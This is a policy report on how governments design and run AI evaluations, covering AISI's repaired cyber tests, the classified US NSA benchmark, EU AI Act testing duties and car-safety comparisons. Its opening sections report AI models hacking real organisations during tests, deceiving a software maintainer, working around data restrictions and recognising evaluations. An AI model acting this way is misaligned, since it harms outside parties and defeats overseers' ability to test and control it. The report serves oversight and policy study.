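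The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems, and within about an hour it ended all the runs and isolated the machines. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests.

AISI says the incident happened partly because it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because that had not seemed necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task seem impossible to solve within the rules. The mistake explains only part of the behaviour, because the model also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

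### What Anthropic found in its records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests measured hacking ability by asking Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day the review began.

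The review had missed some runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, and widened the search to about 481 million records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the wider search found no other cases as serious.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier ones and says they had minimal impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It gives few details, partly because the organisations asked it not to name them.

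### How AISI repaired its tests

AISI's highest-risk tests stayed paused for about two months. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had made three changes with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing that week.

AISI now requires testers to justify internet access, which they used to allow by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so this part of the fix mostly extended an existing practice.

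It also introduced monitoring that tracks each test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope. In July, general security monitoring had detected the problem only after the models had acted.

Finally, it changed how it designs tests. Its designers now assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and they limit in advance what such a model could do. They also check that a model can solve each task by the intended method.

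Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to take similar precautions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". If somebody has misconfigured the machine so that it can reach the internet, the first instruction still applies, but a model relying on the second may treat a real company as part of the exercise.

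Running the tests offline makes them less realistic. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers rely on the internet. If a model fails to break into an offline practice network only because it lacks a tool that any attacker could download, a regulator that treats the failure as evidence of safety may approve a dangerous model. The test's designers can install the tool beforehand, but only if they foresee that the model will need it.

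Stating the limits also changes what the test measures. A model that stays within them shows that it obeys an explicit rule, which is weaker evidence about how it would behave when nobody has thought to give it one. AISI learned what Mythos 5 would do without such a rule because the test had left it out.

The bare test setting can also make models look worse than they are in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses.

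### Models that suspect a test

A realistic setting also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test of its behaviour. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose a regulator runs such a model 100 times to see whether it will delete a company's records without permission, and it never does. If all 100 runs count, the true rate of deletion is probably below 3%. But suppose the model suspected a test in 96 of the runs and always behaves well when it suspects one. Then only the other four runs show how it behaves when it does not, and its true rate of deletion in those conditions could be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This is a worst case, because suspecting a test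 may not change how a model behaves.

Testers can change details of the setting and rerun an episode to see whether the model's behaviour depends on what it believes. Anthropic did this with one of the July cases. It reports that when it made clearer to Mythos 5 that the setting was not a simulation, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked. Anthropic is also trying to inspect models' internal states, because what a model writes about its beliefs may be unreliable.

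Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar but less marked results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that it was in a simulation. So a regulator can still learn a good deal when a model fails a behavioural test, even though passing results have become hard to interpret.

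Testers who agree on the results may disagree about what caused them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test.

### Whether a regulator should run such tests itself

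AISI's experience is some of the best evidence for giving a public testing body its own engineers. AISI's engineers stopped the runs within about an hour, reviewed all 122, rebuilt the controls and recreated the incident to study it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with attracting top technical talent to government despite paying less than the private sector. A body that only commissioned tests would have relied on its contractor for most of this work. Anthropic's cases show how relying on a contractor can go wrong, since neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the machines were online, and the January break-in went undiscovered until August.

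But the companies also diagnosed and repaired their own faults, with help from outsiders such as METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models. AISI needed the NCSC's support and planned an independent review by METR. Even with its own engineers, OpenAI took almost two months to understand what one of its teams had seen in May. The incidents therefore show that somebody with technical skill must be close to the tests, but not that this person must work for the government.

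Much of the repair also concerned running tests safely, which a body has to do even if it uses only other people's tests. AISI's control over design mattered more when it had to correct the tasks and their limits, since a body without that control would have had to ask the test's owner. AISI also wrote a new test to cover the gap it had found by accident. By 28 September, two months after the incident, it had simulated the same kind of attack and found that GPT-6 Astra carried it out more often than earlier OpenAI models.

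However, Mythos 5 would not have tried to deceive that software maintainer if AISI had not been testing it. AISI tested a version with its hacking filters off, which was not on sale to the public. It was also trying out a new test on real models, as any body that writes tests has to do. A regulator that designs tests will therefore create more occasions for such accidents than one that doesn't.

This is a good argument for strict containment, but a weaker one for leaving testing to companies. Taylor notes that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all hacked outside systems during testing, and OpenAI's models did so from machines that should have been offline. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a misaligned model can already do harm before release, during training or internal tests. Ending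 government tests would leave that danger in place. Much of the risk AISI added came from its decision to leave the internet connection open, which it has since changed.

A regulator that wants to write tests for agents therefore has to budget for security engineers and live monitoring as well as test writers. AISI (2026) now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Preventing harm will become harder as models get better at finding flaws, and ordinary mistakes will still happen. For example, AISI ran Zero Energy with its configuration error in November, after the repair.

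## The classified American benchmark for cyber ability

The United States also has a government programme for testing hacking ability. President Trump ordered its benchmark on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The benchmark is classified and is meant to determine which models officials should examine before release, whereas AISI describes its ranges in public and tests models to keep ministers informed.

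### What the order requires

The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA is the military's signals-intelligence agency, and CISA protects civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. All three had to consult White House officials and NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department.

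The same agencies had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, who must first consult other officials. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, because the order's preceding sentence mentions determining only that. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien take it to mean that the director also decides which models have reached the threshold.

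Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and if it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. They also help choose those partners. According to TNW, an earlier plan would have made the review mandatory and allowed 90 days for it.

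The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so a developer can release a covered model without showing it to anybody. A Senate bill would make NSA review compulsory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). But the government already has other powers, and its most drastic known action against a frontier model did not depend on the benchmark. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the scheme, describes an export-control directive that the Commerce Department sent to Anthropic on 12 June. Within ninety minutes it led to the worldwide suspension of public access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, a month before the benchmark was due.

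The order's only word about revising the benchmark is "maintain". It sets no schedule for revisions, names no event that would trigger one, such as a model reaching the top score, and doesn't require anyone to retest older models. The three agencies share the duty to maintain the benchmark, and none is specifically responsible for revising it. The classified documents may contain a schedule, but the public cannot check. The order provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmark, and with what resources.

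However, the agencies can revise the benchmark quickly, because the order does not write the test into a rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the criteria will not go through the public notice and comment that usually accompany federal standards. Companies lose a chance to object, but the NSA could replace every task without publishing a proposal.

### What is known since August

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework for developers had been complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the official would not say what the framework contained, although the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. The statement was about the framework, so it does not establish that the benchmark was ready.

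The next day officials went through the framework with a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) gives an account from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers only closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or what counts as a national security risk. Several officials, rather than a single agency, review the models, and they want versions as close to release as possible.

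That preference could leave out some of the models that matter most. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Rosen and O'Brien's institute had asked the NSA to include such internal models explicitly.

In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In October the president named the head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Chen, *Trump announces an AI czar for his newly created 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Force will have any say over the benchmark.

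### Reasons for secrecy

There is a good case for keeping the tasks secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed offensive benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data. And the NSA may want to use unpatched software flaws as realistic test items, but it could hardly publish them.

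These reasons for secrecy are weaker for the threshold and weaker still for the procedure. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will be covered, though a secret threshold also makes it harder for them to tune a model to score just below it. A revision date, or a list of the kinds of attack the benchmark covers, would be of little use to a hacker. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy asks for the text of the framework, the names of the participants and the criteria for access, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. It argues that without the material it requests, outside researchers cannot know whether the review tests for failures like the Hugging Face break-in.

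### What CAISI does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, is the government's civilian testing body. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The order does not mention CAISI, though it requires the agencies to consult NIST's director, among others. In May 2026, CAISI had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Axios reports that CAISI was soon told to take the announcement down.

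In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing and work with the NSA, whose expertise he praised (Budd, 2026). CAISI resumed publishing in July with an assessment of GLM-5.2, and NIST also lists later assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three are Chinese open-weight models, which the NSA's framework reportedly leaves out, so the public can read the government's tests of these models but not its classified tests of American ones.

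CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress puts its operational budget at $15 million. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector, and suggested recruiting them for limited terms. The centre also had no permanent director in August, as Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to the Commerce Department.

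The centre is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of its NIST web page. The new name fits the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The centre is still meant to be the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

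### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, is good evidence for the value of writing tests. DeepSeek reported that the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks and found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The table shows five of the benchmarks.

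| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| PortBench (CAISI's private software test) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (CAISI's hacking test) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The models score similarly on the first three tests, and DeepSeek's model beats Opus 4.6 on two. It is well behind on the two tests that CAISI built, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 hard challenges from a university's security-training platform, and CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on it from a sample. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick them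 to make DeepSeek's model look weak.

A government that relied on the tests DeepSeek chose would have estimated the lag at two months instead of eight. But the model also did worse on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that a private foundation wrote and keeps partly secret. So an outside organisation's test could also reveal the weakness, as long as DeepSeek had not chosen it.

CAISI combines the results with a method from school examinations called item response theory, which places models and tasks on one scale. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is

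p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts ability into points. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800 points and Opus 4.6 has 999, so on tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time, Opus should succeed about three quarters of the time.

This method could help an agency keep a threshold steady while changing the test. If the threshold is 1,000 points, the agency can replace easy tasks with hard ones and 1,000 points will still mean roughly the same ability, provided that some models have attempted both the old and new tasks and the new tasks measure the same skill. A threshold of "70% of the tasks" would become stricter each time the agency added a hard one. Nobody outside the government knows which kind of threshold the NSA uses.

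### When most new models exceed the threshold

If the NSA set its threshold around the August deadline, it did so before the autumn models came out. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol from July failed every attempt, while GPT-6.2 Astra from November always succeeded. A threshold that summer's best models had just reached would probably be easy for Astra.

The Last Ones, AISI's older range, shows how quickly such a threshold can stop singling out a few models. Only one model had completed it by April. By 12 August at least five had, including Kimi K3, which did so in one of ten attempts. NIST observes that solving the range is "no longer exclusive to a small set of models". ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn 41 known software flaws into attacks, still separates Kimi K3 from the most capable models. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most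 capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Whether a model like Kimi K3 counts as dangerous would therefore depend on which test the NSA used and how often the model had to succeed.

A threshold that most new models exceed may still be correct. If it marks the ability to take over a small company's network, and ten models can now do that, all ten belong above it. But it no longer helps reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose six developers each finish a model every two months, and every review takes the full 30 days. Reviewers would have a model to examine about half the time if one in six were covered, and about three at any moment if all were.

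The agency could raise the threshold to reduce the workload. It would then stop examining models it had considered dangerous enough to examine a few months earlier, which makes sense only if defences have improved. The reported condition that a model be "state-of-the-art" may have the same effect automatically. A model that matches this summer's best could go unreviewed next summer, even though an attacker could do just as much with it. A higher threshold would also change which models count as "covered" in another part of the order, which directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models for defence.

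The agency could instead keep the old threshold and add a second, higher one for models that need a longer review. This takes only a new number, unless the best models already score near the top of the benchmark, in which case somebody has to write harder tasks. AISI and its partners needed five months to build Zero Energy, while the order allowed 60 days for the whole American process. The NSA may have had suitable practice networks already, but it will need people who can keep building them.

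### One risk only

As written, the order comes close to what supporters of in-house test design want, because the government decides what the benchmark measures and permanent agencies have to maintain it. But the benchmark covers only cyber ability, and a hacking test could not have detected the weapons risk that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos 5.1. Researchers at Rosen and O'Brien's institute want the definition of a covered model to account for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for a model's ability to speed up AI research autonomously.

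This coverage gap comes from the president's instructions, so hiring more test writers at the NSA would not close it. CAISI could cover some of the other risks. It is taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do, which the laboratory trials with novices also tried to measure. But the order attaches no consequences to CAISI's findings.

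### Who should judge the models

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. This is a little too strong, since the order also involves CISA and NIST, but their advice is not an independent check of the tasks. Even skilled test writers need outside checks, as the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro showed.

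The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Outside organisations run these laboratories for the government under long-term agreements. It suggests four: MITRE's national security centre, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the department. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers whose models they assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for federal use.

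The centres would be less independent of the government than of the companies, because they rely on the Defense Department for much of their work and the NSA is part of that department. They could still find a broken task or report that a test had become too easy. The proposal offers an alternative to a regulator that writes everything itself, since a centre with permanent staff could design new tests while the NSA decided how to use the results. However, the Federation proposes the centres as assessors, so somebody would have to give them the extra job of designing tests.

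The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost. The time may be harder to find, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before its first release to partners. Rosen and O'Brien's colleague Theo Bearman says outside evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given. Bearman still wants more outside evaluators involved, because government evaluators alone may not keep up with the number of new models.

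## The European law that requires state-of-the-art testing without fixing a test

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most advanced models to test them with good current methods, but it doesn't specify a benchmark, score or question set. It also lets the European Commission check the developers' work. American officials, by contrast, want a benchmark for deciding which models to examine.

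### What developers have to do

The duty applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, mainly from the most advanced models at any given time. Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, requires developers to evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The requirements to be standardised and to be state of the art can conflict, because the newest methods have seldom had time to become standard. For example, AISI's Zero Energy range was one of the most informative hacking tests of November 2026, but it had only just come into use and contained a configuration error.

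Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. They may rely on it until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that follows neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

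The code's safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets requirements for the quality of tests but leaves their content open. Signatories must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. They must try as hard as a likely attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and guard against a model that hides what it can do. Some testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour nobody predicted. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, which is longer than many companies allow, judging by METR's account.

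Outside evaluators must test the model as well. A developer can skip this if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if its new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the whole process.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can also evaluate a model itself. Under Article 92, it may do so to check whether a developer is complying, if the documents the Office has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes from the Digital Omnibus, the law that amended other parts of the Act in 2026.

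The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the machines it runs on. This access can match or exceed that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging, so that it can't collect the test questions. AISI, which depends on developers' cooperation, has no such powers.

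These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the Office has requested information, but it does not appear to have evaluated a model under Article 92 or fined a developer. This is partly because the Act allows a compliance evaluation only after documents have proved insufficient. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. The requests went to more than thirty providers, according to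 TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that those two companies also received requests about the summer's break-ins, after the Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins. One difficulty may be its definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research before they go on the market. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in may have been one of these.

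### Where the Office gets its tests

The unit that will use the new powers has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter had asked for 100. They also wanted a unit to follow developments at the frontier, because the staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that this was "nobody's job". They cited AISI as a model for recruitment because it approaches leading researchers directly, pays them much more than government usually does and hires them quickly.

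The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts for 2027, if the budget allows. They include posts for technical specialists, who may develop benchmarks and run evaluations, and for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The contracts last one year at first and can be extended to a total of six. Applicants must be EU citizens, know a second EU language and pass the Commission's general recruitment test. The Office is seeking people who can design tests, but for temporary posts rather than the permanent ones that supporters of in-house design have in mind.

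The Office can draw on other experts too. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, has advised the Office on what counts as a general-purpose model, which is a different task from writing tests for dangerous abilities. The scientific panel consists of outside experts who must be independent of AI developers, and the Commission pays them for tasks the Office gives them. The Commission does not need a further selection procedure to appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

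But the Office relies on contractors for most of its new tests. In 2025 it put out a tender worth €9.08 million, divided into six lots. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the value of each lot.

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| Hacking | €2 million |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
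| Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act* asks for similar work on each of the five risks. The contractor holds workshops with the Office to describe how harm could occur and to set thresholds. It then builds new tests that stay private to the Commission, fits existing public tests into the same scheme, and writes a standard procedure for reporting results. It briefs the Office regularly on new models and incidents, and runs more complex studies on request, such as trials of how much a model helps people.

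The contract for the first lot lasts three years. FAR.AI announced in February that it would lead the work, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, FAR.AI, 2026). Technopolis Group is working on the sociotechnical risks.

The budget is small for this kind of testing. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, close to the value of the first lot. The contract also has to outlast several generations of models. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double ten times in three years.

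### What a buyer has to know

To order a useful test, the Office has to decide what it wants to learn from the result. A biology test for the first lot could measure whether a model helps a novice follow a known procedure, or whether it can replace a rare expert. These tests need different questions and different people for the human baseline. The Office also has to specify how far beyond current models' abilities the test should go, and how often the contractor must replace questions. A contract that pays only for delivering a suite would not cover replacements.

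The tender handles some of this sensibly, because the Office takes part in the workshops that set the thresholds. But the same contractor then writes the tests and briefs the Office on new dangers. If the contractor overlooks a risk, the Office may not hear about it from them. Governments that hire the same contractor can also miss the same risks. SecureBio (2026) says its work for the AI Office is its second major government contract for such evaluations, after one from CAISI.

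Checking the finished suite takes more technical skill. The Office could run an old model and a new one on it and compare their scores. It could also pay specialists who didn't write the questions to answer a sample of them. If they check 60 random questions from a large suite and find no faults, the share of faulty questions is probably below 5%. Somebody also has to search for the questions online, and to give the models better instructions and tools in case the contractor's set-up lowered their scores.

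The code expects developers' own evaluation teams to have qualifications such as a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or experience designing a respected evaluation. The Office needs a few people with similar qualifications to check its contractors' work, but it doesn't need enough of them to write every test itself.

AISI also buys tests from outside, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number of evaluations in its suite. A notice from Contracts Finder (2025) describes a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for obtaining them. AISI's own test writers can judge what it buys. The EU also uses AISI's results. A 2026 paper from the Council of the EU cites AISI's research for how quickly AI hacking ability is growing.

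### A dispute over an old suite

Suppose a developer that has signed the code finishes a new model, B. It wants to treat B as "similarly safe" to its older model, A, so that it doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators. It reports that A and B both score 96% on 400 chemistry questions from 2023.

The code allows the exemption only if B scores at most negligibly higher than A on state-of-the-art benchmarks and there are no other reasonable grounds to think B is materially riskier. The AI Office thinks the suite is out of date. B could have scored at most four points higher than A, even if it knew far more chemistry. An outdated test could therefore exempt a more capable model from further testing.

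The developer has to justify its claim first. It could provide the scores of older models, the questions that A and B missed, and its checks for leaked answers. It might also cite a passage in the code that accepts less advanced methods when they conclusively rule out a risk. That argument would be good if both models had scored 5%, but it fails at 96%.

If these documents do not settle the matter, the Office can consult the Board and open an evaluation. Suppose it runs both models on 150 harder tasks from its contractor, and A solves 38% of them and B 58%. The gap is about three and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. B is clearly better at chemistry than A, though not necessarily dangerous, and the developer should not have treated the two as similar.

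It is harder to show that the developer broke the law by using the old suite. If the contractor's tasks are private to the Commission, they are good for finding out what a model can do, but the developer could not have used them. They are therefore weak evidence of the state of the art available to the developer, or of what it should have known. The Office would have better evidence in published tests, or in tests that other developers were already using at the time.

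Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see much of the file under confidentiality terms. The Commission does not have to disclose its internal documents, but it may have trouble keeping the test questions secret if its findings cite them.

The choice of evaluator could also cause an argument. The Commission must consider whether an outside expert has had contracts with the developer or any other provider in the previous 12 months. This protects independence but loses some expertise, because many of the best testers work for AI companies.

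A 20-business-day evaluation and a 21-day reply period together take seven weeks. Consulting the Board and writing the decisions take more time. The developer can sell B in the meantime. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market while it investigates, but only if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

### Who decides what the state of the art is

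This law's main advantage is that nobody has to amend it when a test goes out of date. No model had completed AISI's range The Last Ones when the code came out, but a developer that still used it as its hardest hacking test would now have trouble calling its testing state-of-the-art.

A fixed number in the same Act has held up less well. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The leaders of the drafting group wrote in 2025 that the threshold once covered a handful of models but could cover hundreds within a few years.

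However, Article 55 does not specify who decides which tests are good enough. Developers do much of the testing at the frontier, so their ordinary practice could become the standard by which the Office judges them. The Office can resist this only if it knows of better methods. The drafters asked the Office to publish guidance continually and suggested reviewing the code about every two years. Sarma and colleagues estimate that many benchmarks would stop being informative between two such reviews. Developers can also fairly complain that they risk large fines under a standard they cannot look up.

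A harmonised standard would make the duty clearer, but Europe is slow to produce them. In 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards by April 2025 for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the deadline. Partly for this reason, legislators postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

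A harmonised standard would also shift the burden of proof, because the law presumes that a developer who follows one complies with the duties it covers. In a dispute like the one over model B, the Office would have to overcome that presumption. If the standard listed particular tests, developers could keep running them after newer models had made them out of date. A standard for choosing and checking tests would last longer, but the Office would still have to judge whether a particular suite met it.

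## Car safety and emissions tests, revised and unrevised

One set of European crash tests is rewritten every few years, while governments left the European emissions test almost unchanged from the 1990s until 2017. Manufacturers designed their cars with both in mind. The crash tests continued to distinguish safer cars from less safe ones, but the gap between emissions test results and actual emissions on the road grew.

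### Euro NCAP's three-year cycle

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) crashes new cars, tests their safety systems on a track and rates each model from zero to five stars. It is a non-profit association based in Leuven, Belgium, whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. According to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*, the members and European governments fund it. Manufacturers don't have to take part, but around 90% of models are tested.

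Manufacturers also pay for some of the testing. Under Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a model bears the costs and usually chooses the laboratory, and a manufacturer can nominate its own models. To limit the sponsor's influence, Euro NCAP selects the test cars at random and does not let the same laboratory test a brand more than three times in a row. If it finds a prototype part in a test car, it repeats the test. It then takes the test cars for the manufacturer's next two models from places such as dealers' stock, at least a month after the first customers have received theirs.

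New tests start from accident data, which members bring to technical working groups. When the Swiss Council for Accident Prevention joined, for example, Euro NCAP said the council would provide Swiss data to help identify where safety systems can prevent severe crashes. Manufacturers then learn of new tests well in advance. According to *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, a roadmap from November 2022 set 2026, 2029 and 2032 as the dates for new tests. In 2025, Euro NCAP released the 2026 test protocols, the written procedures for testing and scoring a car. It has committed to updating them every three years, though no statute requires it to.

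Euro NCAP (2025) says the 2026 update is the largest since 2009. A car now gets a percentage score for each of four stages: safe driving, avoiding a crash, protecting people during a crash, and helping rescuers afterwards. Each star rating requires a minimum score in every stage. Some of the new tests cover equipment that was rare when the old tests appeared, such as electrically powered door handles, which must still work after a crash. Others respond to drivers' complaints about intrusive warnings and about touchscreens that have replaced buttons. Testers also use dummies and simulations that represent a wider range of body sizes.

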